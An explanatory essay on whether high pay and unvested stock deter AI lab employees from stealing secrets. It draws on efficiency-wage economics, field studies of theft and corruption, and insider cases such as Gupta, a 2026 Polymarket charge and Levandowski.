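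*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) builds a theory of unemployment on the problem of workers who might shirk, meaning that they draw a wage without making an effort. If a dismissed worker can find an equal job at once, dismissal is no punishment and everyone shirks. A firm can prevent this by paying an efficiency wage, which is a wage above the going rate. Other firms have the same reason to raise pay, and once they all do, no job has an advantage over the others. But higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people, so a dismissed worker faces a period of unemployment, and the threat of dismissal deters shirking again.

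In their formula, the pay needed to deter shirking is higher when workers can find new jobs faster. Suppose that shirking is worth $20,000 a year to a worker, that an employer takes two years on average to catch a shirker, that a tenth of workers leave each year for other reasons, and that workers discount the future at 5% a year. If finding a new job takes a year on average, the employer has to pay $46,000 a year on top of unemployment benefits and compensation for the effort itself. If it takes three months, the figure is $166,000.

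AI researchers are in short supply, so one who is dismissed from a lab may lose little unless other labs learn why. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that dismissal carries no stigma, which is reasonable for minor shirking but much less so for known theft. A theft conviction could shut someone out of every leading lab, and they would then lose most of what they could have earned in the industry. But if a lab dismissed a suspect quietly to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity, the person might move to a competitor and lose only their unvested stock, which the new employer might replace.

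Employers can also create a bond by paying people later. Edward Lazear argued in 1979 and 1981 that firms may prefer pay that rises steeply with length of service even if workers' productivity does not. In Kevin Lang's summary, workers in effect post a bond by accepting low wages at first, and they get it back as higher wages later unless the firm catches them shirking. Someone who produces $100,000 of value a year but earns $80,000 for five years has left $100,000 with the employer, ignoring interest, and recovers it by earning $120,000 for the next five. Lazear used the same reasoning to explain mandatory retirement, since people whose late-career pay exceeds what they produce may not want to stop working.

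Unvested stock resembles this arrangement most closely during a one-year cliff. By the end of month 11, a researcher with a $4 million grant has worked for about $917,000 of it but owns none of it, so dismissal would take away pay for work already done. With monthly vesting, the lab owes the researcher almost nothing for past work. Unvested stock still deters theft, but only to the extent that the remaining years at the lab would pay better than the same years elsewhere. A rising share price can make that difference large, because a grant made at the old price may become worth several times what a competitor would offer a new recruit.

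*Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1988) uses the term "trust fund" for what a worker would lose if dismissed for shirking. It shows that rising pay is an imperfect substitute for a bond that the worker posts up front. One reason is that new employees have not yet deferred any pay, so their trust fund is empty on their first day, when the employer also knows least about them.

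### Why employers don't rely on large penalties alone

If only the combination of p and W + L matters, an employer could in theory deter theft while spending almost nothing on monitoring, by making the penalty very large. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why real firms don't do this. Bank of America, for example, spent about $1 million a year and used 20 people to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division.

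Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations for why firms don't make more use of bonds. Workers may not have enough cash to post one, but firms rarely ask even for what workers could afford. Workers may also fear that a dishonest employer would invent an offence to keep the money. Olken similarly notes that if officials bought their jobs for a fee, as Becker and Stigler suggested, the state would gain by sacking them without cause. Dickens and colleagues found explanations based on legal limits and morale more convincing. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that impose a penalty greater than the damage done, and employees who think the rules are harsh or insulting may work less willingly.

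Unvested stock avoids some of these obstacles. Recruits don't have to pay anything in advance. Dickens and colleagues note that courts have usually treated dismissal as a legitimate business decision, even when the worker loses more in seniority pay than the firm lost through the offence. They describe an unvested pension as the most natural form of deferred bond, although American law requires employers to vest pensions after a certain number of years. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies efficiency-wage theory to police officers' pensions. However, the fear that an employer will invent an offence remains. A lab whose share price has tripled could save millions by dismissing someone shortly before a large block of stock vests, and employees who suspected it of doing so would value their unvested stock less.

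Very large penalties can also remove the reason to stop at a small offence. If someone believes that copying one document has already put $6 million of stock at risk, copying a thousand more may seem to carry no extra penalty. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains why firms monitor so much, because a firm could make employees forfeit more for more serious offences. Unvested stock doesn't work that way by default, since someone who loses their job normally loses all of it.

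### The diminishing value of money

An extra $2 million would change the life of someone with modest savings more than the life of someone already rich, but we have so far treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Economists often represent this effect of wealth with logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage changes in wealth are equally valuable, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much as going from $10 million to $20 million.

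Under this assumption, a $2 million payment to someone with $200,000 multiplies their wealth by 11 and raises their utility by ln(11), or about 2.40. The same payment to someone with $20 million raises their wealth by a tenth and their utility by ln(1.1), or about 0.095. The first person therefore gains about 25 times as much utility.

Rich employees have less to fear from losing their pay, so they may not be much harder to bribe than other employees. Suppose that two employees, one with $200,000 of savings and one with $20 million, each have $4 million of forfeitable pay and a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, they would lose that pay and the bribe but face no other penalties. The employee with $200,000 would need a bribe of at least $1.7 million, because getting caught would mean losing 95% of everything they have or expect. The employee with $20 million would need about $490,000,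 which is close to the $444,000 needed to tempt someone who cared only about average gains.

The risk of prison reverses the order. If prison felt as bad to each of them as losing nine-tenths of their remaining money, the person with $200,000 of savings would now need $3.4 million and the person with $20 million would need $7.6 million. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because nobody knows how lab employees would weigh a prison sentence. Wealth that an employee already owns protects a lab if the employee fears a penalty that money cannot offset, but it makes theft easier to contemplate if the worst likely outcome is dismissal.

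The less wealthy person's threshold of $1.7 million is high because people with logarithmic utility dislike risk. Becker quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who called even fair gambling an "economic blunder" because each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, though he allowed that some people enjoy the excitement. In this model, the severity of punishment deters cautious people more than its certainty does. Becker discusses a common belief among judges that certainty deters people more, but in the model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. If most researchers at labs are cautious, a large block of unvested stock may deter them more than the basic formula suggests.

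Logarithmic utility doesn't distinguish cash from shares that an employee can't yet sell, so a researcher with $20 million on paper and a large debt due next month counts as rich. It also leaves out what people want the money for, even though someone who wants to start a company may value the last million they need much more than the million before it. And it leaves out how people compare their wealth with other people's.

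### Why owning shares protects the company only weakly

Owning stock probably gives employees only a weak additional reason not to steal. Theft that harms the company reduces the value of the thief's own shares, but each employee owns so little of the company that nearly all of the damage falls on other people.

An employee who owns 0.01% of a company worth $1 trillion holds $100 million of stock. If the employee sells a secret and the share price falls by 1%, the company loses $10 billion in value and the employee loses $1 million. If the buyer paid $2 million, the employee would be $1 million better off, before allowing for the risk of being caught, even though the theft destroyed 5,000 times as much value as the employee received. An employee with a more ordinary $10 million of stock would lose only $100,000. Dickens and colleagues make the same point about managers, whose misconduct can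 cost a firm far more than they gain from it.

The employee might avoid even these small losses. If the theft stayed secret, investors would have no immediate reason to sell, and the employee might sell their shares before a rival visibly used the stolen work. A theft that halved the company's value would cost the 0.01% holder $50 million, but an insider might not expect the leak of a single training method to cause a loss anywhere near that large.

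Forfeiture is a much stronger deterrent than the fall in the share price. If the $100 million holding is fully vested, the employee risks losing 1% of it through the damage to the company, whereas an employee who is caught while it is all unvested could lose the whole amount.

Employees with small stakes in the company also have little financial reason to report a colleague they suspect of theft. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes a similar problem in Indonesian villages, where inviting residents to oversight meetings reduced the theft of wages but not of building materials. Wage theft gave a few workers a strong reason to complain, while the theft of materials left everyone with a slightly worse road. A lab employee who reports a colleague risks an awkward mistake to prevent a loss shared by all the company's shareholders.

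### When the bond fails

The stock part of the bond shrinks as it vests. With a 10% chance of being caught, a new $4 million grant raises the payment needed to tempt its holder by $444,000. At month 18 of the standard schedule, the $2.5 million still unvested adds $278,000, and at month 48 the grant has fully vested and adds nothing. If the share price has tripled by month 18, the unvested stock adds $833,000 instead.

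The bond can stop deterring someone who has already decided to leave. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that a worker who is going to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". Olken and Pande report that mayors in Brazil who could not run for re-election stole more than those who could. Once the insider with $9 million at stake decides to resign, the $6 million of forfeitable pay no longer counts, and the threshold falls from $1 million to $333,000 at a 10% chance of being caught. The other $3 million in penalties still applies, and the insider would also lose the next job if the new employer found out.

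People who steal for a cause, like Kendall Myers, may not want payment. Becker's theory can include them because it counts psychological rewards as income, but it doesn't predict how large those rewards are. Getting caught doesn't take the reward away once the files have been delivered.

High pay and unvested stock are weaker deterrents when an insider is being coerced, because a blackmailer or hostile government may carry out its threat if the insider refuses. For an insider with $9 million at stake and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost of giving in is $900,000. Most people would give up more than that to protect a parent or a child, so a larger stock grant would do little to deter them. A reliable way to report the threat and get help might do more.

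Most employees would turn down a profitable theft because they think stealing is wrong. Olken and Pande represent this with a "dishonesty cost", which they subtract from the bribe to reflect how bad the official would feel about taking it. This cost raises the smallest bribe worth taking by the same amount, whatever the chance of detection. At a 10% chance of being caught, matching the effect of a $1 million dishonesty cost would take $9 million of extra forfeitable pay. Olken and Pande also warn that where corruption is profitable, the people who mind it least gain the most from the job, so they are more likely to seek it. The same could happen at a lab with valuable files and weak monitoring.

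Comparison with richer colleagues may cause resentment, which can lower the dishonesty cost. Dickens and colleagues argue that workers respond to how fairly an employer has treated them as well as to what they stand to gain, and they cite evidence that people who consider their treatment unfair often work less. Suppose a researcher's unvested stock rises from $2 million to $4 million while their teammates' rises from $10 million to $40 million. The researcher is richer but now holds a tenth as much as their teammates instead of a fifth. With a 10% chance of being caught, the extra $2 million raises the threshold by $222,000. If feeling cheated by the wider gap lowers the researcher's dishonesty cost by more than that, the researcher becomes easier to bribe despite the larger grant.

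## Do better-paid people steal less in practice?

Better-paid people sometimes steal less, but the amount they earn seems to matter less than whether they think their pay is fair and how likely they are to be caught. Nobody has published a study of theft among AI researchers, so the evidence comes from factories, shops, highways, hospitals and Indian villages, where people earned far less than AI labs pay and had nothing as valuable to steal.

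### Pay cuts, pay gaps and pilfering

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) measured theft at three factories in the American Midwest, all owned by a company that had just lost two large contracts. To avoid lay-offs, the company cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the factories and left pay at the third unchanged. Every week, staff from headquarters counted the tools and supplies, and Greenberg treated losses as theft if waste, sales or normal use could not explain them.

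Managers announced the cut in two ways that Greenberg had helped plan. At one factory, the company president spent about 90 minutes with the workers, showed them charts of the firm's cash flow, apologised repeatedly and took questions for an hour. At the other, a vice president spent 15 minutes, blamed the lost contracts and offered to answer a question or two. During the cut, the theft rate was 8.9% of stock at the factory with the short announcement, 5.7% at the one with the full explanation and 3.7% at a third, where pay had not changed. The three rates did not differ significantly before or after the cut.

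Resentment explains this pattern better than fear of losing the job. In Greenberg's questionnaires, workers who heard the short announcement rated their pay as much less fair during the cut, while those who heard the full explanation did not. Fear of dismissal can't account for the pattern. Ten weeks on 85% pay costs a worker about 3% of a year's wages, and the company had told workers when full pay would return, so dismissal would have cost them almost as much as before. It would also have cost about the same at both factories, yet one lost far more stock than the other.

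Each treatment was tried at only one factory, so local differences, such as a greater tolerance of pilfering at one site, might have caused the gap. Greenberg also could not tell who took what. Twelve of the 52 workers at the worst-affected factory resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two combined, and some of those twelve may have stolen before leaving. The thieves may not even have wanted the goods, because taking tools is also a way to hurt an employer.

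People may also cheat because of what others earn. In an experiment described in CBIA's *Employees Might Cheat More for Less*, Scott Rick, Leslie John and George Loewenstein paid some people 5 cents and others 25 cents for each correct answer they reported. When everyone knew both rates, the people paid 5 cents cheated more often, which is hard to explain by financial gain alone because they gained less from each lie. The sums were trivial, but the result might apply to a newly listed lab, where recent recruits can read in the press how much the early employees are worth.

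*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that employees' views on how fairly managers made decisions helped to explain how much theft they reported seeing, but their views on whether their pay was fair did not. This fits Greenberg's finding that the same pay cut had different effects depending on how managers handled it. However, the same employees judged fairness and reported theft, and those annoyed with their managers may notice more theft or be more willing to report it.

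Chen and Sandino (2012), in *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, compared convenience stores' wages with what competing stores paid for similar jobs, and measured theft by missing stock and cash. In both of their data sets, stores that paid more than their competitors lost less. According to strategy+business' *Paying for Employee Honesty*, the savings from reduced theft could cover almost 40% of the extra pay. A raise would therefore need other benefits, such as lower staff turnover, to pay for itself.

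This association may not be causal, because a good manager might both pay well and guard against theft. Chen and Sandino also expect their result to hold only where, in the words of the University of Illinois News Bureau, "the payoffs from stealing are not disproportionately high" compared with the extra wages. The payoff for a lab employee with access to model weights is far larger than the cigarettes or few banknotes a shop assistant can take.

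### When officials got a raise

Governments have often raised officials' pay in the hope of reducing corruption. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, cites Argentina, Georgia, Ghana, Peru and Singapore as examples and describes the evidence as mixed. Some cross-country studies find less corruption where public-sector pay is higher, and others find no significant difference.

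Ghana's experience was discouraging. In July 2010 the government doubled police pay, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang tested the effect with records from more than 2,100 truck trips on the nearly 1,000-kilometre route between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Drivers wrote down each stop, how long it took and what they paid. The researchers compared the police with Ghana's customs officers, whose pay had not doubled, and with officials in Burkina Faso.

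After the raise, the police asked for larger bribes. Relative to customs officers, they spent 19% longer at each stop pressing for a bribe and took 25–28% more money, or about 25 cents extra on a typical bribe of just under a dollar. They let more trucks go without paying (19%, up from 10%), but they also stopped each truck more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes as before.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers felt they ought to earn. They credit the idea to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who told them that the police had become more important and now needed an income to match. The researchers had no direct measure of officers' expectations, so this remains a guess. The government had not strengthened enforcement along with pay, and a higher salary deters bribery only if officers fear losing it. That could explain why bribery didn't fall, but not why the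 police asked for more.

The evidence on the size of bribes is also weaker than the evidence on time spent. The sizes of police and customs bribes were already changing differently in some of the years before the raise. Customs officers took smaller bribes after July 2010, and if they did so for reasons that didn't affect the police, the comparison exaggerates the change among the police. But even if the larger police bribes only continued an older trend, doubling police pay did not reduce them.

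Higher pay looked more useful in Buenos Aires, which cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals in 1996 and 1997. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies. Because these goods were the same everywhere, an unusually high price suggested that a buyer might be taking a kickback. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their old level. Higher wages made no difference to prices while auditing was most intense, but once it eased to a moderate level, hospitals with higher wages paid less for supplies.

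The earlier deterrence condition gives a reason for this. Suppose a supplier offers two buyers a $1,000 kickback each, and one has $5,000 of future pay to lose while the other has $10,000. The table shows the smallest kickback that would tempt each buyer, assuming they care only about average gains and would lose the kickback if caught.

| Chance of being caught | Buyer with $5,000 to lose | Buyer with $10,000 to lose |
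| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $51: accepts | $101: accepts |
| 12% | $682: accepts | $1,364: refuses |
| 90% | $45,000: refuses | $90,000: refuses |

Higher pay changes the outcome only in the middle row. Both buyers take the money when there is almost no auditing, and neither does when detection is nearly certain. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief on hospital corruption in Latin America, similarly concludes that raising wages is likely to fail where officials generally go unpunished.

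But prices measure corruption only indirectly. A buyer who fears an audit may shop around more carefully, which would lower prices even if the buyer were no more honest.

### Waiting for a larger gain

Unvested stock gives employees a reason to protect their future at the company. The closest field test of this motive comes from Indian villages, where officials wanted to protect their future opportunities to steal.

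India's rural employment scheme entitles every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials record the work and claim the wages from the government, and they can steal by inventing days of work or underpaying workers. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, compared official records with households' own reports of their work and pay, and found that about three-quarters of the money had gone missing.

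On 1 May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the scheme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees. Workers received no more than before, so the increase went to the officials. They could now make another 15 rupees from each day of work they invented, which made stealing more tempting. But the increase also gave them more reason to keep their jobs, because an official who was suspended or transferred would lose the money from future invented days. Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this deterrent the "golden goose" effect.

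The study could separate this effect from the temptation because about 30% of the projects paid workers by output, at rates that did not change. Stealing from those projects was worth no more than before, but many of their officials had daily-wage projects coming up. Theft from the output-based projects fell by about 78 rupees per village per day, compared with an earlier average of 102. Officials also claimed fewer false days of work in villages where more of the upcoming work paid a daily wage.

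Niehaus and Sukhtankar found no consistent effect on theft from daily-wage projects in the recent past. If the officials were stealing less because they had already taken enough, those projects should have reduced theft as much as future ones. Niehaus and Sukhtankar also found no sign that superiors had begun to visit more often.

Overall, they estimate that theft rose 64% less than it would have after a temporary wage increase. The 90% confidence interval runs from 8% to 120%, so the effect is probably real but might be small. Total theft still went up, and the amount the government spent for each dollar that reached a worker rose from $4.08 to $5.03.

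Like the officials in the study, a lab employee with unvested stock has future gains that depend on keeping the job, so the study supports the idea that such gains can make people steal less. It is more encouraging than the Ghanaian results because the officials responded to expected future income even though they were unlikely to be punished and often stayed in a post for less than two years.

However, the Indian officials were protecting income from theft, so they had a reason to steal more cautiously but not to stop. An engineer with a lawful stock grant can protect it by not stealing. An insider who already sells secrets to a regular buyer would be more like the officials. The more the buyer pays, the more that insider has to lose, which might lead them to copy less at a time and make them harder to catch.

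The officials also stole in small daily sums, each minor next to what they expected to take later, whereas someone who sells a copy of a leading model might make more from that one theft than from all their remaining stock. In the Indian villages, even doubling the elected head's official pay would have added little to what the head stood to lose, because the money stolen in a village came to about 150 times that pay.

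### Does wealth itself make people more honest?

Richer people have fewer criminal convictions. Swedish men in the bottom tenth of incomes are five times as likely to be convicted of a crime over a five-year period as men in the top tenth. But the things that help someone earn a high income, such as education, patience or a stable childhood, may also make them less likely to break the law, so this pattern doesn't show that money makes people honest.

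Lotteries help separate the effect of wealth from the traits of people who become wealthy. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) linked four samples of Swedish lottery players to the national register of convictions. In one lottery, scratch card winners appeared on a morning television show and drew a second card worth between 50,000 and 5 million kronor. Everyone on the show had bought a ticket and won, and only luck determined who won more. If the bigger winners later committed fewer crimes, the money would be the most likely reason.

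An extra million kronor, about $150,000, raised the chance of a conviction within seven years by 0.28 percentage points, from an average of 2.73%, but that increase is small enough to be chance. The data rule out a fall of more than 0.16 percentage points. They also rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the difference in convictions between people with high and low incomes, so most of that difference must come from something other than the money.

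The result is less certain for the crimes that most resemble insider theft. About 0.6% of the sample was convicted of a crime committed for economic gain. The estimated effect of winning on these crimes was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a half. Traffic offences, by far the most common type of crime in the sample, are weak evidence of how someone would respond to a bribe.

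Rich people might also be better at avoiding conviction. Cesarini and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using suspected crimes instead of convictions, for the years with that information. The estimate became a fall of 0.39 points per million kronor, but this too could easily be due to chance.

A lottery prize is like vested stock, because the winner keeps it even after losing a job. The study therefore suggests that wealth an employee already owns does little to make them honest, but it can't show whether unvested stock deters theft. It also suggests that any honesty found among highly paid researchers may come from how labs hire rather than what they pay. A lab that selects people with long academic records and good references may get trustworthy staff, many of whom might have been just as trustworthy on an ordinary salary.

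Money does seem to reduce crime among people who have very little. Cesarini and colleagues cite several studies in which income support for former prisoners and other disadvantaged groups had this effect, especially on crime for financial gain. If this carries over to the workplace, a raise might do more to prevent theft among a lab's lowest-paid contractors than among its researchers.

### Offenders who were already well paid

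Company executives, like lab employees, receive much of their pay in stock. This gives them a reason to overstate their company's results, but researchers disagree about whether it encourages accounting fraud. In 2006, Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia reported that large American companies were more likely to misstate their accounts when the chief executive's stock options were more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for restricted stock. Also in 2006, Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew compared companies accused of fraud with others and found no consistent link between fraud and executives' stock incentives.

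Later studies reached conflicting results. Shane Johnson, Harley Ryan and Yisong Tian found in 2009 that fraud was more likely when executives had more to gain from shares they were free to sell, but that unvested options and restricted stock made no difference. A year later, Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker matched chief executives at similar companies and found that stronger stock incentives were associated with, if anything, fewer irregularities. The results depend heavily on which companies researchers compare, because fast-growing, risky firms tend to rely heavily on stock and may differ in other ways that lead to fraud. All these studies also miss undetected fraud.

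Accounting fraud props up the share price, at least for a time, while selling a company's secrets is more likely to lower it. Owning stock could therefore encourage an executive to commit accounting fraud but discourage them from selling secrets.

Rajat Gupta's case shows that great success doesn't reliably stop someone from passing on secrets. Gupta, a former head of the consulting firm McKinsey, sat on the board of the bank Goldman Sachs. In September 2008, the board held a call about a $5 billion investment from Warren Buffett's company. Within a minute of the call, Gupta phoned Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon, and Galleon bought Goldman shares just before the market closed. A jury convicted Gupta in 2012, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $5 million.

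Gupta did not trade on the information himself, and prosecutors did not show that Rajaratnam paid him for it. In a recorded call, Rajaratnam speculated that Gupta wanted to join the "billionaire circle". If so, Gupta was comparing himself with far richer people, but this is only another offender's opinion of his motives.

Anil Kumar, a senior partner at McKinsey, admitted selling Rajaratnam confidential information about clients for $500,000 a year. Kumar was already rich by most people's standards, but Rajaratnam persuaded him by saying, according to Kumar's testimony, that his knowledge was worth more than he was being paid for it.

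Employees can now profit from a secret without a partner like Rajaratnam. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If traders think an event has a 1% chance, a contract on it costs about one cent and pays a dollar if the event happens, so someone with inside knowledge can multiply their money many times.

In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, over bets on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* puts his gains at more than $1.2 million. The complaint accuses him of using confidential company data to bet on matters related to Google, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). One alleged bet was that the musician d4vd would be the most searched person of the year, when market prices implied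 a chance near zero. Fortune (2026) reports that the charges are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and that they carry a maximum sentence of 50 years in prison.

These are allegations, and they concern business information, not AI research. The American Bazaar, citing his LinkedIn profile, reports that Spagnuolo had worked at Google for more than 12 years, so he was probably well paid and had a career to lose. High pay may do little to deter bets of this size if the chance of getting caught seems low.

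Prediction markets also take bets on when AI labs will release their next models. An employee who knows the date can make money by betting on it, without copying a file or finding a buyer.

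## When do large offers from rival companies lead to theft?

AI lab employees usually profit from what they know by taking a better-paid job at a competitor, which is legal. A few also take files. A large offer can make taking files more or less tempting, depending on whether the files would raise their pay at the new job and what the new employer would do if it found out.

### Offers of $100 million and more

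Meta made the best-known offers in the summer of 2025, while it was hiring for a new research group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly pay above that. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few senior recruits could get that much, and that it was a package of several kinds of pay, not a signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Meta, called the $100 million signing bonus "fake news".

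Later reports gave higher figures. According to the *New York Times*, Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million from Meta and then accepted about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused an offer from Meta that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

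The dispute over signing bonuses matters because the form of payment affects how much a recruit could lose if caught stealing. A recruit who gets $100 million in cash on the first day owns it, although the contract may require repayment after an early departure. If the same amount comes as unvested stock, a recruit caught with a former employer's files could lose all of it.

Very high pay has not stopped people from moving again. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, Google lost the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year and reportedly returned to OpenAI.

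Top researchers told Axios that besides money, they care about access to computing power and about who decides what gets built. Some worry that AI will eventually automate much of their work, so they want to sell their expertise while it is scarce. This worry could weaken the deterrents against theft, because someone who expects only three more years of high pay has less to lose from a conviction than someone who expects 20.

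Changing jobs is lawful, and most people who do it take nothing they shouldn't. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and the AI industry there depends on this freedom. When xAI sued OpenAI for hiring xAI's staff, OpenAI (2025) pointed out in a court filing that xAI's founders had themselves come from OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

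### How a new employer changes the incentives

Suppose a researcher has $2.5 million of unvested stock, and a competitor offers a new $4 million grant plus a make-whole award of $2.5 million. If the researcher accepts and the old lab later discovers that they copied files before leaving, the lab has no unvested stock left to cancel.

However, the researcher now has $6.5 million to lose at the new lab. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of being caught and would then face $3 million in other penalties. By the formula used earlier, copying the files has to bring in about $1.06 million to be worthwhile if the new lab would dismiss a thief, but only about $333,000 if it would ignore the theft. A large offer therefore strengthens the deterrent only if the new lab is willing to dismiss a thief.

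The new employer rarely pays for stolen files directly. Any reward usually comes through the job or a stake in a new company. A salaried recruit may have agreed on pay before copying anything, so the files might help only with a bonus. A founder who owns a large part of a start-up gains much more if the stolen work helps it succeed.

In a hypothetical example, a recruit has a $10 million package and could use stolen files to raise the chance of a $1 million bonus by 20 percentage points. A founder owns 30% of a start-up that would sell for $600 million if its product works, and the files would raise the chance of success from 20% to 25%. If caught, each would lose the whole job or stake and face $3 million in other penalties.

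| | Salaried recruit | Founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value of the job or stake without theft | $10 million | $36 million |
| Amount the files add | $200,000 | $9 million |
| Average result of copying, with a 10% chance of being caught | Loss of $1.1 million | Gain of $4.2 million |
| Chance of being caught at which copying stops paying | 1.5% | 19% |

The founder has more to lose than the recruit but is still much more tempted to steal. Job candidates may be in a similar position to the founder, because they don't yet have an offer to lose and might think confidential material would help them get one.

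People also take files for reasons that have little to do with this calculation. They may feel that their work belongs to them, or want to keep some of it for reference. A recruit on a very large package may worry about living up to it. These motives could affect rich employees as much as anyone else, and someone who doesn't think of copying as theft may never consider the penalty.

### What earlier thieves took, and when

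The best-known research on employees who leave with company secrets comes from CERT, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) uses court records and news reports to examine 48 cases of theft, all committed and prosecuted in the United States.

The 48 cases fell into two types. In 27 of them, an "entitled independent" acted mostly alone and took information to a new job or a side business. The other 21 involved an "ambitious leader", who recruited insiders to steal for some larger purpose, such as starting a competing company.

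| | Entitled independents | Ambitious leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction with the job | 33% | 10% |
| Had helped to develop what they stole | 37% | 62% |
| Began planning more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% |
| Stole something within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% |
| Deliberately deceived the employer about it | 22% | 43% |

At the time of the theft, 65% of the insiders had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company. Someone outside the company had actively recruited the insider in only a quarter of cases, so the new employer usually hadn't asked for the theft.

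Few of these insiders sold what they took. Only about two of the 21 ambitious-leader cases (10%) involved selling the information to a competitor. In the rest, the insiders planned a competing product, hoped to attract the old employer's clients or were already working with a competitor. Of the entitled independents, 37% had no specific plan and took the information in case they ever needed it.

Moore and colleagues attribute many of the thefts to a sense of ownership. They suggest that employees who spend years on a product come to see it as theirs, especially when managers praise their contribution. One man stole his employer's software and marketed it, then wrote a long manuscript claiming that everyone at his trial had lied. This sense of ownership would help explain why fewer than a quarter of the entitled independents tried to deceive their employers, even though 41% of them had signed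 agreements giving the company ownership of their work.

The figures support this explanation less well than the anecdotes do. Moore and colleagues write that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to steal work they helped to create, but their numbers show the reverse, with 37% of entitled independents doing so against 62% of ambitious leaders. They also had few interviews with the insiders, which makes motives hard to judge. Someone who takes a file openly may feel entitled to it, or may just not expect anyone to check.

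The timing is clearer but could partly reflect how companies look for theft. Across both types, 56% of the insiders stole within a month of leaving. Security teams have more reason to examine the recent downloads of someone who has just resigned than those of someone who stays, so thefts by people who stay may be harder to find. The 56% is also a share of the insiders who stole, so it doesn't measure how likely a departing employee is to steal. If 1,000 people resign and ten of them steal, most of the thefts can fall in the last month even though 99% of those who resign take nothing.

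Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be generalised to other cases with confidence. They did not compare offenders by pay, but pay does appear as a grievance. One insider stole the company's client database after managers refused a raise and, while leaving, threatened to put it out of business.

### Anthony Levandowski

Anthony Levandowski was already very rich when he took files from Google. Fortune (2020) reports that Google's payments to him included a $120 million bonus. He was a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. Uber agreed to buy Otto that August for more than $600 million in stock, on condition that the team met technical goals.

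Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 over the alleged theft of its secrets, and Uber fired Levandowski in May. The companies settled a year after the suit began, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, received Uber shares worth $245 million. Gizmodo notes that Uber and Levandowski denied throughout that Waymo's secrets had reached Uber's servers or been used in its development work.

In August 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, involving about 14,000 files. He pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 32. That count covered a single document, a weekly update on the project's progress, which he admitted taking to benefit himself and Uber. He also admitted downloading thousands of files as he prepared to leave Google, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

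Judge William Alsup told Levandowski that "this is the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen." In August 2020, he sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution to Waymo. Levandowski never served the prison term, because Alsup postponed it during the COVID-19 pandemic and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Levandowski lost far more money in a separate arbitration case. Google accused him of breaking his employment agreements by luring colleagues away to compete with it, and was awarded $179 million, including interest and costs. He filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, on the day a court confirmed the award. The award was larger than the $120 million bonus, but mainly because of how he had recruited people. The pardon for his crime did not cancel this debt.

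Levandowski stole from Google even though it had paid him a fortune. His case is also partial evidence about whether forfeitable pay deters theft, because Google still owed him some of his bonus when he left. Waymo's 2017 complaint noted that Otto announced its sale to Uber shortly after Google made its last payment to Levandowski. If that timing was deliberate, he kept the sale quiet to protect the money he was still owed, but the risk of losing that money didn't stop him from stealing.

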